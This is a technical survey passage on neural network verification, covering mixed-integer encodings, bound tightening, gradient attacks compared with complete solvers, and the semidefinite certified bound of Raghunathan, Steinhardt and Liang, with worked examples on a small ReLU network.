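A third option, which takes more computation, is to keep the binary variables of the earlier neurons and solve a full MILP for each limit, as Cheng and colleagues and Fischetti and Jo did. Tjeng and colleagues argue that this can help even if the solver doesn't finish, because it maintains a valid upper bound throughout its search and one can use that bound whenever one stops it. Cheng and colleagues had asserted that an unfinished calculation is of no use. In their own experiments, however, Tjeng and colleagues used no method more demanding than linear programs.

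*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a study of verifiers on deployed networks, describes the same two stages in the published software, MIPVerify. It adds that the interval calculation rounds lower limits down and upper limits up to allow for rounding errors. Most current verifiers no longer solve a linear program for every undecided neuron. According to *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), they instead pass bounds through the network, which takes less computation.

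### Using only the inputs in question

The limits also depend on the set of inputs. To test whether small changes to an image can alter its label, the verifier needs to check only images within ε of the original. Tjeng and colleagues apply this restriction before computing any limits. They report that none of the four earlier mixed-integer verifiers did so.

Both neurons in the small network are unstable over the full square. Suppose instead that a query covers only inputs with x1 between 0.5 and 1 and x2 between −0.2 and 0.2. Then x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between 0.3 and 1.2, so both neurons are always on. Therefore y equals 2·x1, and a single linear program finds the maximum of 2.

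If we instead computed the limits over the full square and added the smaller box as a constraint afterwards, we would get the same answer. But the encoding would still contain two binary variables and the loose limits of −2 and 2, and the solver would have to rule out the impossible setting of each variable during its search.

### Encoding a wrong label

Instead of solving a separate problem for each wrong label of an image classifier, Tjeng and colleagues put them all into one problem by encoding the highest score among the wrong labels. Let these scores be s1, …, sn, let li and ui be the limits on si, and let t be the highest of the scores. Each label gets a binary variable ai, and the constraints are:

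t ≥ si for every i

t ≤ si + (1 − ai)(vi − li) for every i

a1 + … + an = 1

Here vi is the largest upper limit among the other wrong labels. The last line makes exactly one binary variable equal to 1. For that label, the first two lines give t = si. For every other label, the second line excludes nothing, because si − li is never negative, so the right-hand side is at least vi. The misclassification constraint then requires the right label's score to be less than t.

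Before this step, the verifier can ignore any label whose highest possible score is no higher than the lower limit on another label's score, because that label can never be the only winner. Suppose that three wrong labels have scores in the ranges 3 to 6, 1 to 4 and −2 to 2. The third can never score higher than the first, so it drops out. If the right label always scores at least 5, the second also drops out, and only the first could still cause an error. If every wrong label drops out, the property holds and no search is necessary.

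The verifier uses the progressive method here too, and stops refining the limits on a label once it can rule that label out. On one digit classifier, described below, it ruled out an average of 6.57 of the nine wrong labels per image. On a classifier that Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang trained, it ruled out none and took an average of 312 seconds per image.

The encoding of the maximum also covers max-pooling layers, which pass on only the largest value in each group of neurons. Liu and colleagues point out that one can instead build a maximum from ReLUs, because max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + q. Convolutions, average pooling and the shortcut connections of residual networks are linear, so they need no binary variables. This let Tjeng and colleagues encode image classifiers from pixels to labels, including one with 107,496 units.

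### Finding the closest violation

In the basic query, the user chooses ε and the solver looks for any violation within that distance. Tjeng and colleagues also use the solver to find the smallest change to an image that gives it a wrong label. The size of this change is the image's minimum adversarial distortion. The constraints on the network and the wrong label stay the same, but the changed image x′ can lie anywhere in the valid range of pixel values, and the solver minimises its distance from the original image x.

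The distance can be measured with the l-infinity, l1 or l2 norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel. To minimise it, the program adds a variable e with two constraints for every pixel j, e ≥ x′j − xj and e ≥ xj − x′j, and the solver minimises e. The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, so every pixel gets its own variable with the same two constraints, and the solver minimises the sum of these variables. For the l2 norm, the ordinary straight-line distance, the solver minimises the sum of the squared changes. This needs no extra variables, but the objective is quadratic, so the solver must handle mixed-integer quadratic programs. None of the three norms adds binary variables.

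The choice of norm can change the result. In the small network, take the input (0, 0.5), where y is 0.5, and look for the closest input at which y reaches 1.5:

| Norm | Closest input | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 |
| l1 | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.75 |
| l2 | (0.5, 1) | about 0.71 |

The l-infinity norm measures only the largest change in any coordinate, so the diagonal move to (0.5, 1) is shorter than changing x1 alone. Under the l1 norm, which adds the changes together, the diagonal move has length 1 and changing x1 alone is shorter.

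This objective gives more information than the basic query. If the minimum l-infinity distance is 0.5, y stays below 1.5 at every closer input, so one calculation covers every smaller ε. But the input set is no longer a small box, so fewer neurons are likely to be stable. A verifier can also find the same distance by repeating the basic query and halving the range of possible ε each time.

### What each improvement was worth

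The earlier mixed-integer verifiers had no public code, so Tjeng and colleagues could not run them for comparison. Instead, they removed one improvement at a time from their own verifier and measured its running time.

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake checked whether changing each pixel of an MNIST image by at most ε = 0.1 could make a network mislabel it. The network had two convolutional layers followed by a layer of 100 neurons, with 4,804 ReLUs in total. It was trained with Kolter and Wong's method, which was designed to make it provably robust. The verifier ran on a machine with eight virtual processors, with a limit of 1,200 seconds on the main search.

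| Version | Build time (s) | Solve time (s) | Total (s) | Mean search nodes | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All improvements | 3.44 | 0.08 | 3.52 | 1.91 | 0% |
| No progressive tightening | 7.66 | 0.11 | 7.77 | 1.91 | 0% |
| Limits not restricted to nearby images | 1.49 | 56.47 | 57.96 | 649.63 | 0.47% |
| Same constant on both sides | 4,465.11 | 133.03 | 4,598.15 | 1,279.06 | 3.00% |

Times are averages per image, and each search node is one linear program.

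Without progressive tightening, the verifier went straight to linear programs instead of using interval arithmetic first. This roughly doubled the total time, but the number of search nodes stayed at 1.91, as expected if early stopping does not weaken the encoding.

In the version with unrestricted limits, the verifier computed l and u once for all valid images and reused them. This took 3,593 seconds at the start, which the table leaves out, but it reduced the build time per image. However, the limits were so loose that the solve time rose about 700-fold.

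For the last row, Tjeng and colleagues tested the earlier encodings by replacing l and u with −M and M, where M was the larger of −l and u for each neuron. The total time rose by a factor of about 1,300. At that rate, the full test set of 10,000 images would take almost a year and a half, compared with ten hours for the complete verifier. Almost all of the extra time went into computing limits, not the main search. Tjeng and colleagues do not explain why, but a plausible reason is that looser limits in one layer leave more neurons undecided in the next, and each of these needs its own linear programs.

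From these results, Tjeng and colleagues expect their verifier to be several orders of magnitude faster than verifiers that use a symmetric constant, and at least ten times faster than Fischetti and Jo's. They are extrapolating from one network, which suited the method unusually well. The solver needed no branching for more than 95 per cent of that network's images. On the classifier trained by Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, which has only 500 ReLUs, it explored an average of 4,641 nodes per image, even with every improvement enabled.

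### The comparison with Reluplex

Reluplex, the leading exact verifier of the time, also searches through the on/off cases, but it combines logical reasoning with linear arithmetic instead of calling a MILP solver. Tjeng and colleagues compared their verifier with Reluplex on finding the smallest change that would give a digit a chosen wrong label. Their verifier was two to three orders of magnitude faster when the change was measured in the l-infinity norm.

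Tjeng and colleagues took the times for Reluplex from *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), by Weng, Zhang and colleagues. On a network labelled as having two layers of 20 neurons, Reluplex took between 38 and 360 seconds per image, depending on how the wrong label was chosen. With a third layer, it took between 4.7 and 12.6 hours. Both networks are tiny. Weng and colleagues used a single thread at 2.0 GHz, while Tjeng and colleagues used eight virtual processors at 2.2 GHz. The difference in hardware could explain a factor of about nine at most, so Tjeng and colleagues' method still has a large advantage.

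The same study's own incomplete method, Fast-Lin, was much faster, taking about 3 milliseconds per image on the smaller network. However, it gives only a lower bound on the distance to the nearest violation. For randomly chosen wrong labels, this bound averaged 0.031, while the exact average from Reluplex was 0.078. The tightest linear-programming bound in the comparison was 0.032. Both bounds therefore understate the network's robustness by more than half.

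### The choice of solver

Tjeng and colleagues ran most of their experiments with the commercial solver Gurobi. They also tried two open-source solvers, Cbc and GLPK, on the network from the table of improvements. They measured its adversarial error, which is the share of test images that the network mislabels, either unchanged or after some allowed change. Each counterexample raises the lower bound on this share, and each proof of robustness lowers the upper bound.

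| Solver | Lower bound | Upper bound | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 4.38% | 4.38% | 3.52 |
| Cbc | 4.30% | 4.82% | 18.92 |
| GLPK | 3.50% | 7.30% | 35.78 |

Gurobi settled every image, so its lower and upper bounds are equal. Cbc left about 0.5 per cent of images undecided, but its upper bound improved on the previous best of 5.82 per cent, from Kolter and Wong. GLPK left 3.8 per cent undecided, and its upper bound was worse than Kolter and Wong's. All three solvers received the same encoding, so a user without a commercial licence could have got a noticeably weaker result from the same method.

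Specialised searches soon outperformed general-purpose solvers on some networks. *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2019) tested MIPplanet, another method that relies on a commercial solver, on a wide network with a two-hour time limit. MIPplanet failed to finish 74 per cent of the queries, while a search that had learned which neuron to split next failed to finish under 10 per cent. But MILP solvers remained competitive on smaller problems. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) found that existing MILP-based tools did better on many established benchmark networks than the verifiers then considered the best.

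Better limits helped these solvers too. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022) gave a MILP solver tight limits on the neurons, computed by a separate program, and the solver then solved four more problems on one competition benchmark than any competing tool. It needed little branching because it first generated cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude fractional solutions without excluding any real run of the network.

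## Does the solver find violations that gradient attacks miss?

The solver does find violations that gradient attacks miss. When Tjeng and colleagues ran their solver and a gradient attack on the same image classifiers, the solver found a violation for every test image on which the attack succeeded and for many on which it failed. But attacks also work on networks too large for a solver, where they are often the only method that finds violations.

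### How the attack searches

The attack was projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues proposed for generating adversarial examples. It starts from a random input in X and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the violation at the current input, which shows how the violation changes with each coordinate.
2. Move the input a fixed distance in the direction that increases the violation. For an l-infinity ball, the usual version moves every coordinate by the same amount, up or down according to the sign of its slope.
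3. If a coordinate has left X, move it back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.

The attack ends when it reaches a violation or runs out of steps. (Authors who use the opposite sign for the violation minimise it, hence "descent".)

A gradient attack on the claim "y ≤ 1.5" for the small network starts at (0.2, 0.5) and uses a step of 0.25. Only h1 is on at this point, so y is 0.7 and rises with both inputs. The first step leads to (0.45, 0.75), where y is 1.2, and the second to (0.7, 1), where y is 1.7, which violates the claim. If the attack starts in the flat quarter of the square, it never moves, so one random start fails with probability 1/4. Five independent starts all fail with probability about 1/1000.

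A failed attack looks the same whether or not a violation exists. For example, the nearest violations of the claim "y ≤ 0" around (−0.5, 0) lie just beyond an l-infinity distance of 0.25. The l-infinity ball of radius 0.2 contains no violations, and the ball of radius 0.3 contains some in two small corners, but PGD will usually find nothing in either case.

A complete solver distinguishes the two cases. With ε = 0.2, both pre-activations lie between −0.9 and −0.1, so both neurons are always off and the claim holds. With ε = 0.3, the solver searches for an input with y ≥ 0.001 and returns one such as (−0.2, 0.3), where y is 0.1.

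### PGD against the solver

Tjeng and colleagues measured the adversarial error of several classifiers on the full test set of 10,000 images. A better search finds more counterexamples and so gives a higher lower bound on this error. The small MNIST network in the table has the layout they used to test their improvements, and the large one has ten times as many ReLUs. All five versions come from training methods that make a network provably robust up to the ε shown.

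| Network | ε | Mislabelled without any change | Lower bound from PGD | Lower bound from solver | Upper bound from solver | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Small | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Small | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Large | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12% | 24.19% | 34% |
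| Small | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 48.98% | 43% |

The last column, calculated from the others, gives the share of violations found by the solver that PGD missed, excluding images that the network mislabels without an attack. PGD missed only 27 violations at ε = 0.1 but 976 at ε = 0.4, which is more than two in five.

These errors can distort a comparison between networks. At ε = 0.3, the large network is 3 percentage points ahead of the small one when measured with PGD. The true difference is about 1.6 points according to the solver's bounds, so almost half of the apparent advantage came from violations that PGD missed.

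The gap was smaller on some other networks. For a small network trained on adversarial examples generated by PGD, the lower bound rose only from 4.10 to 4.21 per cent, but the solver left about 3 per cent of the images undecided, and some of those may also have violations. On two classifiers for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the bound rose from 48.23 to 49.84 per cent and from 76.52 to 77.29 per cent.

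### Why PGD misses violations near the edge

To see which violations PGD missed, Tjeng and colleagues used the solver to find each image's minimum adversarial distortion, the distance to its nearest violation. They grouped the vulnerable images by this distance into bins 0.01 wide and ran PGD on each image from a single random start. They did this for the four versions of the small network.

PGD nearly always succeeded when the nearest violation was very close to the image, but its success rate fell sharply as that distance approached ε. When the nearest violation was equally far away, PGD generally did worse on networks trained for a larger ε.

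Their explanation uses the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, which is the set of starting points from which the attack ends up at that example. With one random start, the chance of success is the share of the allowed set that lies in some basin. If the nearest violation is close to the image, violations probably fill more of the ball around the image, and their basins are probably larger. If the nearest violation is almost ε away, there may be only a few violating inputs at the edge of the ball, and few starting points lead to them.

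The same effect is extreme in the ball around (−0.5, 0). The slope is zero outside the two violating corners, so the attack succeeds only if it starts in one of them.

| ε | Share of the ball that violates "y ≤ 0" | Chance that 100 random starts all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25% | practically zero |
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 6% |
| 0.26 | 0.15% | 86% |

In a real classifier the slope is seldom zero over such a large region, and the attack more often stops at a local maximum that is not a violation. The explanation is also still partly conjecture, because Tjeng and colleagues did not measure the basins, which would have required many random starts for each image. They compared averages over bins instead.

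They conclude from the result that one could train a network so that as many of its nearest violations as possible lie just inside ε. The network would then appear robust under PGD although it was not.

### What a stronger attack would change

PGD's results depend on its settings. Tjeng and colleagues do not give the number of steps, the step size or the number of restarts for the attack in their comparison, so it is hard to judge how much of the gap more computation would have closed. They report settings only for the attacks they used in training. For one network, the attack took eight steps of 0.334 with ε = 0.1. If the step size is in units of pixel value, each step is longer than the full width of the ball, which is 0.2. For another network, the attack took 200 steps of 0.1 with ε = 0.15.

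Better attacks soon followed. Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked ReLU networks without gradient descent, so they had no step size to tune (*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness*, 2019). They found as many violations as PGD, and sometimes significantly more. AutoAttack, which became a standard test, runs four attacks in turn. According to *Fast and Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with Minimum-Margin Attack* (2022), two of them are versions of PGD that adapt the step size during the search, which works significantly better than a fixed step.

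A stronger attack could raise the figures in the table's PGD column but not the solver's figures for the small network, which are exact because the lower and upper bounds agree. The gap would shrink, probably by a good deal, but there is evidence that it would not always vanish. *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities* (2022) used a complete solver to find some violations closer to the original image than those AutoAttack had found. Against the older Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for the smallest successful change, the solver found a closer violation in 85.2 per cent of cases. The median improvement was 6 per cent and the largest 14 per cent.

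These improvements are small, but they matter when a test uses a fixed ε. If an attack finds its closest violation at a distance of 0.100 and the solver finds one at 0.094, an evaluation based on the attack would wrongly count the image as robust at ε = 0.095. Similarly, PGD's failures cluster near the edge of the ball.

### Attacks on larger networks and other properties

An attack only has to run the network and compute its gradient, so it can handle networks for which no solver finishes. But most attacks search only for inputs that change the label, so they cannot directly test a claim such as "y ≤ 1.5" or a rule about a drone's steering.

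Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, in *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks*, remove this restriction by building the property into the network. Their method negates the property and splits the result into alternatives, each a list of linear inequalities that must all hold. For each alternative it constructs a new classifier with two labels, "no violation" and "violation":

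1. A layer in front of the network stretches inputs between 0 and 1 to the ranges in the property.
2. The original network runs unchanged, and its inputs are also passed forward so that later layers can use them.
3. A layer behind the network has one ReLU for each inequality. Its output is zero if the inequality holds and positive if it fails.
4. The score for "no violation" is the sum of these ReLUs, and the score for "violation" is always 0. A tie counts as a violation.

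The sum is zero only when all the inequalities hold, which is exactly when the input violates the original property. The original property therefore holds if and only if every new classifier labels all its inputs "no violation". An attack that changes this label produces a real counterexample.

For "y ≤ 1.5" in the small network, the front layer computes x1 = 2·u1 − 1 and x2 = 2·u2 − 1, with u1 and u2 between 0 and 1. The negated claim is y > 1.5. We again replace the strict inequality with y ≥ 1.501, so the score for "no violation" is ReLU(1.501 − y). The score is 0.501 at (0.5, 0), where y is 1, and 0 at (1, 0), where y is 2. The rewriting doesn't make the search easier, because the slope is still zero wherever both original neurons are off.

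Shriver and colleagues tested a property of DroNet, a network that steers a drone from camera images. If the predicted probability of a collision is at most 0.1, the steering angle must stay within 5 degrees of straight ahead. The network can violate this by steering too far left or too far right, so the property produces two classifiers, each with one inequality for the angle and one for the probability.

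One study compared five attacks and a random-testing tool, TensorFuzz, with four verifiers, including Reluplex. Each run had up to an hour on eight processor cores.

| Benchmark | Problems | Violations found by verifiers | Violations found by attacks and random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE (self-driving car, two networks) | 100 | 33 | 82 |
| MNIST, output relations | 20 | 17 | 20 |
| DroNet | 10 | 0 | 10 |

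The attacks found 82 violations on DAVE, including all 33 that the verifiers found. On the smaller DAVE network, with 10,277 neurons, the attacks were almost ten times as fast as the only verifier that found a violation. On the larger one, with 82,669 neurons, no verifier found a violation, and the median time for successful attacks rose only from 20.2 to 20.7 seconds.

The comparison is not entirely even, because none of the four verifiers was a mixed-integer program like that of Tjeng and colleagues. The verifiers also found no violations for DroNet partly because their software did not support the network's shortcut connections. They did well on the small ACAS Xu networks, which have only five inputs, and one was often faster than the attacks, but the attacks still found three violations that the verifiers missed.

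No single attack was reliable either. DeepFool, which looks for a small input change that changes the label, found 44 violations on the smaller DAVE network and none on the larger. TensorFuzz found the most violations of any attack or testing tool on ACAS Xu but none on DAVE, which has 30,000 inputs. Shriver and colleagues therefore recommend running several attacks in parallel, alongside a verifier. The verifier is still necessary because the remaining 18 DAVE problems have neither a violation nor a proof, so nobody knows whether those properties hold.

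### Attack first, search afterwards

Many verifiers now try a quick attack before the slow part of their work, which they can skip if the attack succeeds. *PEREGRiNN* (2020) uses the simplest approach, testing random inputs from X. The verifier in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* instead runs two versions of PGD against every wrong label, each with five restarts of 50 steps.

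The same order appears in recent entries to VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes one entry, NNV, which first tests a fixed number of inputs. If none is a counterexample, NNV computes an approximate set of possible outputs, then a more precise one, and finally the exact set where possible. The competition rewards such a search because it gives as many points for a counterexample as for a proof.

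Other tools combine the two differently. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes ACT, which uses falsification techniques within its branch-and-bound search. *FocusBranch* (2026), which verifies networks against changes to a limited number of pixels, falls back on a MILP solver to find adversarial examples and confirms each one by running the network.

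How much time the first attack saves depends on how many queries have a violation and how easy those violations are to find. Deshmukh, Savin and Arya (2026), in *Veriphi*, report that attacks settled 40 per cent of 512 MNIST queries at ε = 0.1 and cut the average time from 1.21 to 0.22 seconds. The 40 per cent is a share of all queries, including any without a violation. The results need caution because the share of images verified for one network rises from 18 per cent at ε = 0.01 to 78 per cent at ε = 0.08. This share should fall as ε grows, since an image that is robust at the larger ε is also robust at the smaller one.

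The figures from Tjeng and colleagues allow a better estimate. On the small network, PGD alone would have found violations for 89 per cent of the vulnerable images at ε = 0.1 and 57 per cent at ε = 0.4, again excluding images that the network mislabels without any perturbation. Most images have no violation at ε = 0.1, so PGD would have settled only 222 of the 9,811 correctly labelled images (2.3 per cent), leaving the solver to process the other 9,589. At ε = 0.4, PGD would have settled 18 per cent of the correctly labelled images.

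## How does the bound of Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang work?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a network is safe, and an exact solver may not finish in time. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) instead computes an upper bound on the violation. A bound below zero rules out every attack within the allowed input set. The method covers networks with one hidden layer and input sets that are l-infinity balls. It replaces the true maximum with a quantity that is easier to compute in three steps, each of which can only raise the bound.

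### From the margin to the steepest slope

For an image x0, its correct label and one wrong label, the violation at an input x is the margin g(x), which is the wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. An attack succeeds if it finds an input with a positive margin in the ball of radius ε around x0.

For a linear margin, the worst attack is easy to find. If g(x) = 2·x1 − 3·x2 − 4, the attacker raises x1 by ε and lowers x2 by ε, which raises the margin by 5ε. At x0 = (0, 0) the margin is −4, so no attack with ε below 0.8 can succeed. In general, the largest possible rise is ε times the l1 norm of the gradient, which is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes.

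The slopes of a neural network vary between inputs, so the gradient at x0 alone cannot bound how much the output changes nearby. At the input (−0.5, 0) of the small network, both slopes are zero, yet y rises to 0.1 within a distance of 0.3. Some earlier defences failed for this reason. They trained the network to have a small gradient at each training image, but the margin curved sharply close to the image, and stronger attacks succeeded.

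Raghunathan and colleagues therefore use the steepest slope anywhere in the ball. If we walk in a straight line from x0 to x, the total change in the margin is the sum of the small changes along the way. The slopes on this line can never be steeper than the steepest in the ball, so:

g(x) ≤ g(x0) + ε · (largest l1 norm of the gradient in the ball)

### Letting the neurons switch freely

The largest gradient norm is still hard to find, because the gradient depends on which neurons are on. With one hidden layer of m neurons, the margin is

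g(x) = v1·h1 + … + vm·hm + a constant,

where vj is the weight of neuron j in the wrong label's score minus its weight in the right label's score. The slope of g in the direction of input i is the sum of vj·sj·Wji over all neurons. Here Wji is the weight from input i to neuron j, and sj is the slope of the activation function at that neuron. For a ReLU, sj is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. The input x affects the gradient only through these sj.

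The second step lets every sj take any value between 0 and 1, even if no input produces that combination of values. This step uses no other fact about the activation function, so the method also works for the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function that a mixed-integer linear program cannot represent exactly. A sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so its bound on the change in the margin is a quarter as large.

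In the small network both v1 and v2 are 1. The slope of y is s1 + s2 in the direction of x1 and s1 − s2 in the direction of x2. The l1 norm is then

|s1 + s2| + |s1 − s2| = 2 · (the larger of s1 and s2) ≤ 2.

The full input square is the ball with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1, and y is 0 at the centre. The bound is therefore y ≤ 2, and 2 happens to be the true maximum.

In a larger network one cannot read off the maximum like this. To prepare for the last step, Raghunathan and colleagues remove the absolute values with the identity |a| = max t·a, where t ranges from −1 to 1. This adds one variable ti for each input. For the small network, the problem becomes:

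maximise t1(s1 + s2) + t2(s1 − s2), with each t between −1 and 1 and each s between 0 and 1.

This is a quadratic program because its objective contains products of two unknowns, and it is not convex. One could solve it by trying every combination of on and off for the s variables, since the best t for each combination is easy to find. That takes four trials here but 2^500 for a network with 500 hidden neurons.

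Raghunathan and colleagues compare the problem to MAXCUT, the problem of dividing a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. If each vertex gets the value 1 or −1 according to its group, the number of such edges is also a quadratic expression in variables between −1 and 1. MAXCUT is NP-hard, but Goemans and Williamson had shown in 1995 that a semidefinite program approximates it well. In *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022) proved that the quadratic program for these networks is MAXSNP-hard, so no efficient algorithm can approximate every case as closely as one likes unless P = NP.

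### Replacing numbers with arrows

The third step is the semidefinite relaxation. It begins by putting all variables on the same scale. If we replace each s by (1 + s)/2, the new s runs from −1 to 1, like t, and the objective for the small network becomes:

½ · (2·t1 + t1·s1 + t1·s2 + t2·s1 − t2·s2)

Next, put the constant 1 and the variables into one list, q = (1, t1, t2, s1, s2), and let P be the 5-by-5 matrix that contains the product of every pair of entries. For example, the entry of P in row t1 and column s2 is t1·s2. The objective is quadratic in q but linear in P. It equals a quarter of the sum of all entries of P, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of a fixed matrix M:

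| M | 1 | t1 | t2 | s1 | s2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| t1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| t2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| s1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| s2 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The factor is a quarter rather than a half because every product appears twice in P.

The matrix P of a real list q has three properties. Its diagonal entries are at most 1, because they are squares of numbers between −1 and 1. It has no negative eigenvalues. It has rank one, which means that all its rows are multiples of a single row. The relaxation keeps the first two properties and drops the third, the only one that makes the problem non-convex. The result is a semidefinite program, and solvers can find its maximum reliably.

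Dropping the rank condition replaces each number in q with a vector of length at most 1, and each product of two numbers with the inner product of their vectors. This is because a matrix with no negative eigenvalues and a diagonal of at most 1 is a table of inner products between such vectors. Vectors along a single line behave like ordinary numbers, but letting them point in different directions may make the objective larger.

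In the small network it does. Let the arrows for 1 and t1 point east, t2 north, s1 north-east and s2 south-east, all with length 1. The inner product of 1 and t1 is 1. The inner products of t1 with s1, t1 with s2 and t2 with s1 are all 1/√2, and that of t2 with s2 is −1/√2. The objective is then

½ · (2 + 4/√2) = 1 + √2 ≈ 2.414.

With ordinary numbers it cannot exceed 2.

Anyone who implements the method should build M from the quadratic expression, as we did here, because the matrix printed in the paper mistakenly pairs the constant 1 with the s variables instead of the t variables. Liu and colleagues repeat this mistake in their survey. The small network doesn't reveal it, since both versions give 1 + √2. But for a single neuron y = ReLU(x1 − x2) with centre (0, 0) and ε = 1, the printed matrix gives a bound of 1, although y is 2 at (1, −1), so a verifier that used this matrix could certify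 a false claim. The error is probably a misprint, because the preceding line of the derivation is correct, and the equivalent matrix of Wang and colleagues pairs the constant with the input side.

### A bound from any choice of c

A solver that stops before it reaches the maximum over P has only a lower bound on that maximum, which certifies nothing. The companion minimisation problem, the dual, avoids this because any values of its variables ci, one for each row of M, give a valid upper bound.

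To see why, subtract ci from each diagonal entry of M and call the result M − diag(c). Let μ be its largest eigenvalue, or 0 if all its eigenvalues are negative. Let D be the number of rows. We can split the sum of the products of M and P into two parts:

1. The part from M − diag(c) is at most μ times the sum of the diagonal entries of P. Since each of these entries is at most 1, this part is at most D·μ.
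2. The part from diag(c) is the sum of ci times the i-th diagonal entry of P. Since these entries lie between 0 and 1, this part is at most the sum of the positive ci.

Together with the earlier steps, this gives:

g(x) ≤ g(x0) + (ε/4) · (D·μ + the sum of the positive ci)

A better c only makes the bound lower. The small network has D = 5, and different choices give the following bounds on y over the full square:

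| c | Sum of positive entries | μ | Bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 2.449 | 3.06 |
| (2, 3, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 0.414 | 2.52 |
| (2, 3.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5) | 10 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (2, 2 + √2, √2, √2, √2) | 9.657 | 0 | 2.414 |

Even c = 0 gives a usable bound. In the second row, the entries of c alone would give a bound of 8/4 = 2, but they are too small to remove all the positive eigenvalues, so the term D·μ raises the bound to compensate. The third row uses only round numbers and still proves "y ≤ 2.5".

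We can check the last row without computing any eigenvalues. If we multiply the square of each entry of q by the matching entry of c, add up the results, and subtract 2(2·t1 + t1·s1 + t1·s2 + t2·s1 − t2·s2), what remains is

2(1 − t1)² + √2·(s1 − (t1 + t2)/√2)² + √2·(s2 − (t1 − t2)/√2)².

This is a sum of squares, so it is never negative. The subtracted expression is therefore at most the sum of the entries of c, which is 4 + 4√2, and a quarter of that is 1 + √2. The arrows described above reach the same value, so no other c can give a smaller bound.

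### What the bound settles

For the three claims about the small network, the results are:

| Claim | Upper bound on the violation | Result | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≤ 2.5 | −0.086 | proved | true |
| y ≤ 2.2 | 0.214 | undecided | true |
| y ≤ 1.5 | 0.914 | undecided | false |

The bound is positive for both of the last two claims, so it does not show which of them is true. The method also returns no input that could settle the question.

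The method is therefore a falsification method only in a limited sense. Like the searches for a counterexample, it treats finding the worst violation as a maximisation problem. But because it solves a relaxation of that problem, it can only prove that no counterexample exists, not find one.

The optimal P may still point to an input that violates the property. The t variables describe the direction in which the attacker changes each input. In the small network, the row of P for the constant 1 has the entries 1 and 0 for t1 and t2, which suggests the input (1, 0). Running the network on this input gives y = 2, which violates "y ≤ 1.5". Raghunathan and colleagues do not use P in this way. In general, the suggested input is not guaranteed to violate the property, so it would serve as one more starting point for an attack.

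### How loose the bound can be

Each of the three steps can make the bound looser. For three balls in the small network, the bounds on y after each step are:

| Ball | True maximum | After step 1 (steepest slope) | After step 2 (free neurons) | After step 3 (SDP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre (−0.5, 0), ε = 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.48 |
| centre (−0.5, 0), ε = 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| centre (0, 0), ε = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.41 |

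In the smallest ball both neurons are always off, so y is 0, but the second step allows them to switch on. In the ball with ε = 0.3, the first step makes the bound loose. A neuron switches on only near two corners, but the bound uses the slope there for the whole distance from the centre.

Only the third step, the semidefinite relaxation, has a proven limit on how much it loosens the bound. Raghunathan and colleagues treated the relaxation as a heuristic. Wang and colleagues, who describe their own semidefinite program as essentially the same, proved that its optimum is at most about 1.783 times that of the quadratic program. This factor is Grothendieck's constant, which comes from a 1953 theorem about replacing signs with vectors in sums of products. Briët, de Oliveira Filho and Vallentin (2010), in *Grothendieck inequalities for semidefinite programs with rank constraint*, note that an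 inequality of this type can also describe the error of Goemans and Williamson's relaxation of MAXCUT.

Nobody knows the exact value of the constant. Li, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *The Grothendieck Constant is Less Than $\frac{\pi}{2\log(1+\sqrt{2})}-10^{-5}$*, lowered the 1977 upper bound of 1.7822 by about 0.00006. A much better guarantee is unlikely. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, if P ≠ NP and the unique games conjecture from complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can beat this factor on a closely related matrix problem. In the small network, the semidefinite bound is only 1.21 times the quadratic one.

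The other two steps have no such limit. For the smallest ball in the table, the true maximum is 0 and the final bound is 0.48, so no constant factor relates them. This is partly because the bound on the slope ignores the biases, which, as Wang and colleagues point out, help determine which neurons can be on together.

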